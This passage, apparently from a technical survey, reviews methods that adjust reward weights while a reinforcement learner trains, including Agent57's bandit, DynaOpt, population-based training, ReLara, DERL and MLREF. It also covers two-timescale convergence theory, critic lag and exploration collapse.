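In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called *arms*, and receives a score for that arm only. It has to divide its tries between arms that have scored well and arms it has rarely tried. Algorithms for this problem are also called bandits.

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used a bandit to adjust how much an agent explores in 57 Atari games. In some of these games, hundreds of actions can pass before the first points. Agent57 therefore adds a reward for novelty, which is high in states unlike those the agent has already seen. If $r^e$ is the game's reward and $r^i$ is the novelty reward, policy $j$ trains on

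$$r_j = r^e + \beta_j\, r^i$$

Agent57 has 32 such policies, each with its own novelty weight $\beta_j$ and discount factor $\gamma_j$. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, and policies with more weight on novelty have lower ones. Each episode has four steps:

1. The bandit picks one of the 32 pairs $(\beta_j, \gamma_j)$.
2. The agent plays the whole episode with that pair's policy, apart from occasional random actions.
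3. The bandit records the game score, without the novelty reward or any discounting.
4. The episode goes into a store of experience, from which the learner trains policy $j$.

To pick a pair, the bandit uses a slightly modified version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar R_j + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar R_j$ is the arm's average score, $n_j$ is the number of times the bandit has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. An arm with 2 tries gets a bonus about three times as large as an arm with 20.

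The policies improve during training, so old scores become misleading. The bandit therefore uses only the latest 160 episodes, and it picks a pair at random half the time. Those random picks give each pair an average of only 2.5 episodes in the window, so the mean scores for pairs the bandit otherwise rarely picks are very noisy. A separate bandit picks the policy for evaluation, with a window of 3,600 episodes and only 1% random picks.

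This design avoids most of the moving-target problem. The bandit changes which policy plays and trains, but policy $j$ always has the same reward, so its value estimates never have to adjust to new weights and its best response does not change.

Agent57's learner is value-based, meaning it estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner could use the same design if its network took the index $j$ as an input and each policy were trained on its own episodes.

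The table compares Agent57 with two earlier agents, R2D2 and Never Give Up (NGU). A capped score of 0% matches random play, and anything at or above the human baseline counts as 100%.

| Agent | Novelty reward | Bandit | Average capped score | Games above human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, with Agent57's training loss | No | No | 94.20% | 52 |
| The same, with several discount factors | No | Yes | 96.93% | 54 |
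| NGU | Yes | No | 95.07% | 51 |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 57 |

Agent57 also differs from NGU in that it uses separate networks for game and novelty rewards and a longer training window for its memory. Ablations on ten difficult games help separate the effects of these changes. Adding the bandit raised R2D2's capped score by nearly 20 points, but that bandit chose only discount factors. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe a more modest gain from adding the bandit to NGU with separate networks, where it also chose the novelty weight. Removing the separate networks from Agent57 reduced its performance by more than 20%. Agent57 is therefore better evidence for adapting the discount factor, and for predicting each reward separately, than for adapting reward weights.

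The bandit's choices also show that only some games needed changing weights. In *Gravitar* and three other games, it moved from exploratory policies to ones with less novelty reward and higher discount factors. In *Hero*, it generally favoured a high novelty weight throughout, so a fixed weight might have been enough.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human baseline on every game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut this to 390 million while keeping the 32 policies and the bandit. One change was to train all the policies on every episode. PPO can't do this without corrections, because it needs episodes from the policy it is updating.

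### DynaOpt changes the weights of one policy

Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, used a bandit to adjust reward weights while training a single language-model policy. The model writes counsellors' *reflections*, replies that restate what a client has said. Three rewards score the quality of the reflection, its fluency and its coherence with the client's message. In their method, DynaOpt, the bandit has four arms, one to raise each of the three weights and one to leave them unchanged.

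After a period of training, the controller scores the model's replies to held-out messages. It credits the chosen arm with the total change in the three average scores since the last test. Like any rate of improvement, this signal is noisy and includes progress the model would have made anyway.

An arm's payoff also depends on the current weights. For example, raising the fluency weight may help when it is 0.1 and hurt when it is 0.8. The bandit algorithm, Exp3, can handle changing payoffs, but its performance is guaranteed only relative to the best single arm in hindsight. Here that arm would either raise the same weight at every step or never change anything, so the guarantee is weak.

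DynaOpt's weight update has a further problem. If $p_i$ is the probability of choosing reward $i$ and ε is a small exploration rate, the formulas in the paper multiply the chosen weight by

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{4\,p_i}\Big)$$

taking the formula's undefined constant to be the number of arms. The logarithm of the weight rises by $\epsilon/(4p_i)$ with probability $p_i$, which is an average of $\epsilon/4$ for every reward. The bandit's preferences therefore cancel out, and the ratios between the weights drift at random. In the paper's plots, however, the coherence weight rises along with the probability of choosing it, so the actual code may use a different probability. Multiplying the chosen weight by a constant factor avoids the problem.

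The table shows the change in each score relative to the model before reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs. The contextual version of DynaOpt also gives the bandit the current weights and average scores.

| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at a time, in rotation | −5.02% | +11.36% | +5.51% |
| One reward at a time, chosen by a bandit | −3.03% | +9.54% | +5.42% |
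| Equal weights | +4.48% | +8.13% | +5.36% |
| DynaOpt | +7.80% | +7.03% | +5.02% |
| DynaOpt, contextual version | +6.14% | +8.73% | +5.02% |

DynaOpt did better than equal weights on reflection and slightly worse on the other two measures. Two counselling experts also rated replies from a single run of each method, giving DynaOpt 32.10 out of 100 for reflection and equal weights 28.29. A fixed weighting that favoured reflection might have produced the same trade-off, but Min and colleagues did not test one.

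### Training a population of learners

Bandits try weightings in turn, but an engineer with enough computers can try them side by side. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a method in which several learners train at once, each with its own settings. When the settings are reward weights, each learner repeats this cycle:

1. It trains for a while on its own weighted reward.
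2. The controller measures its task metric.
3. If it is doing badly, it copies the network parameters and the weights of a better learner.
4. It changes the copied weights at random and resumes training.

The whole search takes about as long as one training run, but uses as many times the computation as there are learners.

In a small example from the paper, the task metric is $1.2 - x^2 - y^2$ and two learners start at $x = y = 0.9$. One is penalised only for $x^2$ and the other only for $y^2$. Training alone, each brings its penalised coordinate to zero and stops at a score of 0.39. If the second learner then copies the first learner's position and trains with weights that penalise $y^2$, it can bring the other coordinate to zero and reach the maximum of 1.2. A single learner with equal fixed weights would also reach the maximum, so copying helps only if those weights are unknown.

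In the best-known use of the method with rewards, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams in *Quake III Arena* (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). A match lasts five minutes and involves thousands of actions, so winning is too rare a reward to learn from directly. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent learned from rewards calculated from these points by its own rule. The controller replaced weaker agents with altered copies of agents that were more likely to win.

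These agents won more often than strong human players. Agents with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below that standard, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The comparison shows that the extra rewards were essential, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of evolving them, because the evolved agents also had a different network and trained against a varied population.

### What copying does to the comparison

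Immediately after a copy, two learners have the same parameters but different reward weights. Any difference between them at the next check comes from the new weights or from chance, so comparing them is fairer than comparing learners with separate histories.

However, the check covers only a short stretch of training, so the method has short-horizon bias. In the earlier hopper example, a survival weight of 0.5 gives a longer distance than a weight of 0 only after 33 updates. A population that makes its first comparison sooner would discard the better weight. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the same weakness with learning rates. Good hand-tuned schedules keep the rate high for much of training, while greedy selection favours rates that improve performance sooner and ends with worse results.

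Copying also makes it harder to tell which reward weights made a learner succeed. A winning learner inherits its parameters from a series of ancestors trained with different reward weights, and it may have started using its current weights only recently. It may also have won by luck. Its final reward weights may therefore work badly for a new learner trained from scratch.

### A reward agent trained beside the policy

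A controller can also be a reinforcement learner in its own right. In ReLara, which Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, a *reward agent* sees each state and action and outputs a suggested reward $r^S$. The policy trains on

$$r = r^E + \beta\, r^S$$

where $r^E$ is the task reward and β is a fixed weight. The reward agent trains on $r^E$ alone, treating the policy as part of its environment. Both agents learn from stored experience and update at the same time. To avoid outdated rewards, the learner asks the reward agent for a fresh suggestion whenever it uses an old step.

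Ma and colleagues tested ReLara on ten control tasks that gave a reward only for meeting the goal. ReLara had the highest average return over training on eight of them. On a task where a four-legged robot had to travel a set distance, it averaged 67.8, compared with 9.6 for SAC, the best alternative. On the other two tasks, ReLara was slightly behind PPO at reaching with a robot arm and slightly behind two methods at driving a car up a hill. A β of 0.2 or 0.3 often gave the best results, while larger values could make results more variable.

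The reward agent's suggestions are random at first, which pushes the policy to try different actions. By step 100,000 in the car task, the agent was giving higher rewards near the goal. Using it only in the second half of training delayed learning, and using it only in the first half made later performance less steady.

It is less clear how the reward agent learns. The published algorithm stores suggestions for training the reward agent, but the policy never uses them because it always trains on fresh ones. The task rewards that follow a stored suggestion therefore provide no direct evidence of whether that suggestion helped. A comparison with suggestions that stayed random would show how much of the gain comes from extra exploration, but Ma and colleagues did not report one. They acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence and that ReLara may do harm when the task already gives frequent,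 informative rewards.

### Judging a reward by a learner's whole lifetime

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) gives a reward agent direct feedback on whether its rewards helped. Each trial starts with an untrained policy, which learns a robot-arm task with PPO for 4,000 steps. The reward agent supplies the policy's rewards and is trained to maximise the task reward over the whole trial. It is a network with memory, so its rewards can depend on everything that has happened in the trial.

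The reward agent also trains with PPO. It treats the policy's learning as a black box, so it doesn't differentiate through the policy's updates, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of updates. Its learning signal is noisier than a meta-gradient because the agent has to learn from experience how rewards affect the policy's learning. Each update of the reward agent uses 30 trials, or 120,000 steps of policy training.

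New policies trained with the learned rewards succeeded more often at reaching, closing a door and pressing a button than policies trained with hand-designed rewards. The advantage held when the same objects were in new positions. But after training on ten kinds of task, the reward agent helped much less on five new kinds. The comparison also doesn't count the training of the reward agent itself, so the method makes sense only when many similar tasks can reuse that agent.

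### DERL trains a model to write reward formulas

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to language models. In their method, DERL, a small outer model with 0.5 billion parameters writes formulas that combine four rewards. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, one reward is for completing the task and the others are for progress in the first, middle and last thirds of the attempt. One formula was

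$$g_1 + 0.5\,\big(g_2 + 0.5\,(g_3 + 0.5\,(g_4 + 0.5))\big)$$

which gives the four rewards weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, plus a constant that has no effect under GRPO.

At each outer step, the model writes eight formulas. The controller trains a separate policy with each formula from the same starting point, measures each policy's success on validation tasks, and uses GRPO to make the better formulas more likely. The method is "differentiable" only in the sense that policy gradients update the model that writes the formulas; no derivative passes through the training of the policies.

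The outer model converged in about ten steps on ALFWorld, five on ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and eight on mathematics. This required up to 80, 40 and 64 policy-training runs respectively, followed by a final run with the best formula. The table shows success rates on familiar and new kinds of task.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
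|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four rewards | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DERL | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, carrying parameters forward | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

The formulas clearly mattered, particularly on new kinds of task, but it is less clear that the outer model had to learn. In an ALFWorld example that lists every formula from four outer steps, the best validation score was 89.5% in the first step and 89.8% in the last. One formula that appeared in both steps scored 88.5% and then 87.5%, so chance alone can change a score by more than that 0.3-point gain. The outer model learned to avoid useless formulas, but choosing the best of the first eight would have worked almost as well.

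On MATH, a set of competition problems, DERL reached 60.2%, compared with 58.8% for rewarding correct answers alone. A simpler reward function reached 62.9%. Cheng and colleagues fitted its 12 weights to imitate the correct-answer reward, without training any policies. On easier school problems, it scored 85.5%, slightly below DERL's 87.0%.

The version that carries parameters forward starts each round from the best policy of the previous round, as population-based training does. With this version, success doubled on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but barely changed on new kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to rewards that adapt as the policy improves, but picking the best of eight policies after every round could also explain it. An engineer could separate the two explanations by picking and copying policies in the same way while keeping the reward formula fixed.

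### Language models that redesign the reward

DERL's outer model starts with little information about which formulas work. Eureka, a 2023 method, instead draws on a large language model's existing knowledge. The model takes the task description and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one, then gives the results to the model, which revises the best function. In its standard set-up, Eureka tests 16 functions in each of five rounds, or 80 training runs in total.

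Because Eureka rewrites the whole function each time, it can lose parts that worked. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores these parts as separate rewards in a pool. After each round, the language model can add, delete or revise them. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the controller goes back to the previous pool.

MLREF gives each reward two scores. The language model proposes a weight based on its understanding of the task, and the controller measures how closely the reward tracked the task metric in the previous run. If $R_k(t)$ is the smoothed value of reward $k$ at training step $t$ and $P(t)$ is the smoothed task metric, the measured score is

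$$c_k = \max_{0 \le \ell \le L}\; \text{corr}\big(R_k(t),\, P(t+\ell)\big)$$

where the delay $\ell$ allows for rewards that take time to improve performance. The controller also correlates the changes in the two curves, and combines the results.

An exponential moving average then smooths both scores so that the weights swing less between rounds. Suppose the language model's proposal for one reward alternates between 0.2 and 0.6. If each new proposal counts for 30% of the average, the swing shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.07. The controller then puts the two scores on comparable scales and takes their weighted sum as the final weight. A bonus like Agent57's makes rarely used rewards more likely to be selected.

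Correlation can mislead the controller. A hopper's forward speed rises with the distance it covers, whether or not the speed reward caused the improvement. A survival reward that reaches its maximum early stays flat afterwards, so it may get a low score even if the robot could not have learned without it. The language model's judgement can correct some of these errors, which is a good reason to combine it with correlation.

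Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and a tree-search method on 17 simulated robot tasks. They ran MLREF's search three times and kept the best result. Each search had nine rounds of three versions, so the total was 81 training runs, about the same as Eureka's 80. MLREF had the best average score on both groups of tasks, by 25.2% on one and 6.6% on the other, but it was best on only 6 tasks, while Eureka was best on 8. A few large gains raised MLREF's averages considerably. For example, it scored 0.997 for opening a cabinet, where the next best method scored 0.701.

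They also tested the weighting rule by letting the language model set the weights alone on three tasks, which cut performance to an average of 64% of the full method's. Most of that drop came from stacking blocks, where the full method's score varied widely between runs (0.313, standard deviation 0.244). On the other two tasks, performance was 94% and 84% of the full method's. Replacing the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o cut the average to 41%, so the choice of model mattered more than the weighting rule.

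### Runs, noise and the number of weights

| Method | Training needed | Basis for comparing options | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | One run | Average of recent episodes | Choice among 32 fixed settings |
| DynaOpt | One run, with regular tests | Difference between two tests | Three weights |
| *Quake III* population | 30 learners at once | Results of many matches | Rewards for game events |
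| ReLara | One run with two agents | Task reward | A reward at every step |
| Black-box reward agent | 30 short runs per update | Task reward over each run | A reward at every step |
| DERL | 40 to 80 runs | One validation score per run | A formula with four rewards |
| MLREF | 81 runs | One run per version, plus correlations | A pool of rewards and their weights |

Agent57's bandit handles noise best because it can try the same option many times and average the scores. DynaOpt can't do this, since its policy and weights have changed by the next test. A population can recover from a bad copy if other good learners survive. DERL and MLREF usually judge each reward function by a single run, so a lucky run can easily make a reward function look better than it is. Retraining the best few candidates with new random seeds helps guard against this and takes little extra compute.

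The number of weights affects the methods differently. With five values for each ratio, a bandit has a manageable 25 arms for two ratios but 3,125 for five. A population-based search doesn't have to list every combination, but its random changes become less efficient as the number of weights grows. With 100 weights, a random change has a typical alignment of about 0.1 with the best direction, where 1 is perfect. A reward agent can produce a different reward at every step because it learns from many steps in each run. Language models can narrow the search by using the meaning of each reward, so they are most useful when the designer doesn't know which rewards to include.

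For a robot like the hopper, with three known rewards, 75 runs would cover a sweep of 25 fixed weightings with three seeds each. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their methods with a sweep of that size. An engineer who has the compute for 80 runs should therefore try the sweep first. If there is time for only one run, a bandit over a few fixed settings is the safer choice, provided the learner can train several policies in one network.

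## Setting the pace of weight changes

The best interval between weight changes depends mainly on how fast the learner adapts, which an engineer can measure before switching the controller on. If the interval is too short, the controller measures the learner while it is still adapting to earlier changes, but an interval that is too long leaves time for only a few changes before training ends.

### How far the learner falls behind

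Suppose the learner closes 10% of the gap to its best response at every step, and each weight change moves the best response by 1, always in the same direction. If the gap is $g$ just before a change, it is $g+1$ just after, and $n$ steps of learning multiply it by $0.9^n$. The gap stops growing when

$$g = 0.9^n\,(g+1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{0.9^n}{1-0.9^n}$$

| Steps between changes | Gap just before the next change | Changes in 1,000 steps |
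|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 20 |

If the controller changes the weights at every step, the learner is nine changes behind, so the controller's measurements mostly reflect old weights. If it waits fifty steps between changes, the measurements reflect the current weights, but the controller can move the best response by only 20 in the whole run. If the right weights are 40 changes away, it won't reach them before the run ends, whereas a controller that changes the weights every ten steps will reach them after 400 steps.

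Making smaller changes more often doesn't avoid this trade-off. A change of 0.1 at every step moves the best response as fast as a change of 1 every ten steps, and the average gap is 0.9 in both cases. The advantage of the larger, rarer change is that the gap has shrunk to 0.54 by the time the controller takes its next measurement. Small changes disrupt the critic less, because its predictions never become badly wrong all at once.

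If the changes alternate in direction at every step, the gap is only 0.47, but the learner hardly moves. In effect, it trains on the average of the two sets of weights.

### The two-timescale argument

Convergence proofs let the controller become slower and slower relative to the learner. Let $a_k$ be the learner's step size at update $k$ and $b_k$ the controller's. The standard conditions are

$$\sum_k a_k = \sum_k b_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(a_k^2 + b_k^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{b_k}{a_k} \to 0$$

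The infinite sums allow both the policy and the weights to move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. Step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$ for the learner and $k^{-0.9}$ for the controller meet all the conditions. After a million updates, the ratio of the controller's step size to the learner's has fallen to 1.6% of its starting value.

Because the weights barely change from one update to the next, the learner converges as if they were constant and is practically always at its best response to them. The weights therefore follow the path they would take if every measurement came from a fully trained learner. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) sets out the theorem behind this argument. The theorem requires that, for each setting of the slow quantity (here, the weights), the fast one (the learner) has a single stable resting point that moves continuously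 as the slow one changes. The slow quantity can then settle only where its average update is zero.

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, applied this theory to a learner with a policy, a critic and a Lagrange multiplier. In such methods the critic usually moves fastest and the multiplier slowest. Borkar's analysis also uses the *envelope theorem* from economics, which explains why a multiplier needs no meta-gradient. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the best weighted reward the learner can reach with multiplier λ:

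$$V(\lambda) = \max_\theta\big[J(\theta) - \lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d)\big], \qquad V'(\lambda) = -\big(J_C(\theta^*)-d\big)$$

Changing λ also moves the best response $\theta^*$, but small movements around a maximum have no first-order effect on the value. The slope of $V$ is therefore minus the violation, so raising λ in proportion to the violation is gradient descent on $V$. In the earlier one-parameter example, $V(m) = \tfrac12 m^2 - 2m$, which is lowest at $m = 2$, the resting point found there. $V$ is always convex, so if the learner always finds its true best response, the multiplier can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

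Neural-network learners may find only a local optimum. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) proves that its multiplier method converges to a policy that meets the limit, but the proof assumes that every local optimum of the learner's cost-reduction problem meets the limit.

Most training runs break the step-size conditions as well. With constant step sizes, the learner always lags behind the changing reward weights by an amount proportional to the controller's speed. Many PPO runs lower the learning rate to zero by the end, so the learner slows down while the controller keeps changing the weights at the same rate. Freezing the reward weights before the learning rate becomes very small avoids this and lets the final policy settle.

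### Following a general task metric in a single loop

The envelope theorem doesn't help with a general task metric, because the best-response policy maximises the weighted reward instead of the metric. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for this harder case. In a bi-level problem, one optimisation problem (here, choosing the reward) contains another (training the policy).

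Their method updates the critic, the policy and the weights at every iteration, with much smaller steps for the weights than for the policy. To avoid the second derivatives in the implicit gradient, it trains two policies side by side. The plain policy maximises the weighted reward, and the nudged policy maximises the weighted reward plus a small multiple κ of the task metric. For reward weights, the estimate of the meta-gradient is

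$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{J_i(\text{nudged}) - J_i(\text{plain})}{\kappa}$$

The controller raises the weight on a reward if the nudged policy earns more of it. We can check the estimate on the earlier robot with weighted reward $v - wv^2$, using speed as the task metric. At $w = 0.5$ the plain policy moves at speed 1, and with κ = 0.1 the nudged policy moves at 1.1. Their effort rewards are −1 and −1.21, and dividing the difference by κ gives an estimate of −2.1, close to the exact value of −2. With κ = 0.01 the estimate is −2.01, but dividing by 0.01 also multiplies any sampling noise by 100. Zeng and colleagues therefore shrink κ gradually.

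Progress is measured by the expected squared length of the meta-gradient. To bring it below ε, the method needs at most on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples if the learner keeps a constant entropy bonus, and $\epsilon^{-10}$ if the bonus fades to zero. Halving ε therefore raises the upper bound by a factor of 8 with a constant bonus and 1,024 with a fading one. The bounds have unknown constants, so an engineer can't use them to predict how many steps a run will take.

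### Why the entropy bonus matters

In the three-action problem discussed earlier, the best response jumps from always choosing B to always choosing A as the first weight passes 0.5, however slowly the controller changes the weights.

An entropy bonus makes the best response unique and lets it move smoothly. The table shows how often the best policy chooses A.

| Entropy weight | First weight 0.49 | First weight 0.51 |
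|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37.6% | 56.1% |
| 0.005 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

As the entropy bonus fades, the same change in reward weights moves the learner's best response further. The learner's guaranteed rate of progress towards that response also falls, in proportion to the entropy weight, so the controller has to slow down for both reasons. With a constant bonus, Zeng and colleagues reduce the ratio of the controller's step size to the policy's to a tenth of its starting value over a million iterations. With a fading bonus, they reduce it to about 1/250 of its starting value.

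The drawback of keeping the bonus is that the controller finds good weights for a deliberately random learner. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, where the controller chose the position of the learner's goal, a fading bonus gave better results than either a large or a small constant one. The method also beat a nested-loop version, in which the learner trained for many steps between updates to the goal's position. That result supports making small, frequent changes, but the problem was small enough to store the policy as a table, and Zeng and colleagues' proof covers only such policies. In their language-model experiment, which used small four-layer networks, they set the bonus to zero.

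The guarantee also applies to the best iteration so far, and a designer who can't measure the exact meta-gradient won't know which iteration that was.

### Waiting for the learner between changes

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, analyse a nested loop. The learner trains until its action probabilities are within about δ of its best response, and the controller then takes a step of size α. After $T$ changes, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

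$$\frac{1}{\alpha T} + \delta + \alpha$$

Making more weight changes shrinks the first term, and making each change smaller shrinks the last term, which comes from noise. Only a better-trained learner shrinks the middle term. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$, the first and last terms add up to $2/\sqrt T$.

This bound makes the trade-off in the tracking example clearer. Suppose the budget is 10,000 steps, all hidden constants are 1, and δ is the gap from that example.

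| Steps between changes | Changes | $2/\sqrt T$ | δ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 250 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 125 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The best interval here is about 40 steps. Halving it does more harm than doubling it, because the learner's gap grows quickly once the interval is too short, so an engineer who is unsure is safer choosing a longer one.

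Most rounds can be short, though, if the controller can direct the learner's training. Thoma and colleagues stop most rounds early and let a few run on, giving the long rounds extra weight so that the average gradient is the same as if every round had been long. At one setting, this cuts the typical training per round from about 10,240 steps to 100, ignoring constants, but makes the gradient noisier.

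The problem is harder when the learner must also satisfy a constraint. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, point out that the learner may then have several best responses, which may change abruptly as the weights change. They define the controller's objective as the expected score of the policy that a finite training run returns. This expected score exists even when the best response isn't unique.

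To find the gradient of that objective, they replace each reward with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The weights now affect training only through these probabilities, so the controller can apply the REINFORCE formula to the whole training run as if it were one long episode. The random rewards add a lot of noise. Every weight change also requires a new run from the original parameters, so the method is closer to a search between runs than to a controller that adjusts weights during a run.

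| Method | Structure | Samples needed | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, constant bonus | Single loop | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Thoma and colleagues, with Q-learning | Nested loop, constant bonus | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | New run per change, with a limit | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading bonus | Single loop | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |

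The rates are for different problems, so they aren't a ranking of the methods. Saxena and Aggarwal's figure is for the case where the learner's error equals ε. Halving only the learner's error multiplies their bound by 64, while halving only ε multiplies it by 4.

All three papers prove convergence to a *stationary point*, where the meta-gradient is zero. This could be the best set of weights, a poor local optimum or a flat region. Thoma and colleagues show how much the outcome can vary on a grid of four rooms. The controller had to steer the learner through a marked square on its way to one of two goals by penalising it for entering certain squares, using as little penalty as possible. Their noisy method succeeded for the harder goal, while a method with exact gradients succeeded only for the goal whose shortest route needed little change. Slowing the controller down would not have helped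 the second method, because the exact gradient itself led to a poor solution.

### A critic that predicts the old reward

Several parts of the learner can lag behind the weights, and they need different remedies. The critic is usually the first to check. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), a study of learners that share a network, derives how much error a moving target adds. If the policy has step size α and the critic has step size β, the policy's movement adds an error of order $\alpha^2/\beta$ to the critic's squared error at each update. The critic removes a share of order β of its squared error, which therefore levels off at around $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. The critic's lag is the square root of this, so doubling α with β fixed roughly doubles the lag.

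A weight change adds a sudden error to this steady one. If a hopper never falls and moves at 2 metres per second, a critic with γ = 0.99 should predict about 100 for survival and 200 for speed, or 300 in total. Doubling the survival weight immediately raises the correct total to 400. A critic that removes 10% of its error per update needs 44 updates to get within 1 of the new total.

As noted earlier, a critic with one output per reward avoids most of this error, because the learner can recombine the outputs under the new weights:

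$$V_w(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s), \qquad A_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i A_i(s,a)$$

Here the new prediction is $2 \times 100 + 200 = 400$ with no retraining. The critic's outputs still have to adapt as the policy changes. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives formulas for PPO with one critic output and one advantage per reward.

Each weight that the controller changes needs its own critic output. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, using separate critics for pushing, gliding and transfer to the real world. Each critic predicts the weighted sum of a group of rewards. A controller could freely change the balance between groups, but changing a weight within a group would make that group's critic out of date.

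Separate outputs may help even with fixed weights. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on several rewards and got better results on all three measures with separate outputs than with one shared output. It didn't test weights that change during training.

If the critic has a single output, the learner can pause policy updates after each weight change and train only the critic for a few batches. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, similarly trains only the critic before the first policy update. It later reuses that critic in a new run after only two rounds of recalibration, but does not carry over the optimiser's running averages, which reflect the old run's gradients.

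*T1* also clips the critic's updates with a threshold of 0.2, which usually stops a prediction from moving much more than 0.2 on each batch. That is reasonable when rewards are small, but the hopper's error of 100 would take about 500 batches to correct. An engineer who adds a controller should turn this clipping off or scale the threshold to the size of the returns.

### Stored data with old rewards

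Outdated rewards in stored experience can make training unstable, as *PEBBLE* (2021) found with a reward function learned from human preferences. Recomputing all stored rewards after each update to this function stabilised training and greatly improved results.

An even simpler remedy works for reward weights, where the learner stores each step's reward vector and applies the current weights whenever it uses that step. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) do this in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, for robots that first learn a task and then learn to do it smoothly and efficiently. Training starts with only the task rewards, and the weight on the other rewards rises from zero once progress levels off. They report that reusing earlier data with recomputed rewards was critical for stability once the other rewards were introduced.

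On four robot-arm tasks, the two-stage method raised the success rate to 97.6%, from 62.1% when the final weights were used throughout. On a mobile robot, it raised the rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. These are averages over only three seeds, but the large gain on the arm tasks supports changing the weights when a penalty would otherwise discourage exploration, and a single switch was enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that in some environments a successful policy got worse after the switch, so fresh labels don't remove every problem.

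### A policy that has stopped exploring

A policy that always acts the same way can't discover that another action has become better. With Gaussian policies, which choose each action by adding random noise to a mean, PPO often shrinks the noise as training proceeds. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that shrinking the noise also makes the optimisation less stable. As the noise's standard deviation σ falls, the gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the curvature about 100 times as sharp, so the largest stable step is about 100 times smaller.

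They tested this on a four-legged robot whose floor changed between slippery and rough every 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO's reward and noise both collapsed after about 4 million steps. An L2 penalty combined with different Adam settings prevented the collapse. Grieco and colleagues then trained ordinary PPO with the noise levels recorded from that method, and it did equally well. Lowering the learning rate as the noise shrank also prevented the collapse, but the learner could no longer adapt, and its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

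In another experiment, they locked one joint of a trained robot arm. Resetting the noise to its original level let the policy solve the altered task within 100 iterations, and a stronger entropy bonus also helped. On a real arm, the reset policy scored 0.045 over 50 targets, while the policies without a reset scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The simulation is better evidence because it used 30 seeds, while the real-arm comparison used only one trained policy per method.

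These experiments changed the robot or the floor, not the reward weights. The remedy should still apply to weight changes, because new weights can also favour actions that the policy no longer tries. The same problem can occur with GRPO. If a language model always writes short answers, raising the weight on detail has little effect until some groups contain a longer answer.

### A network that can no longer adapt

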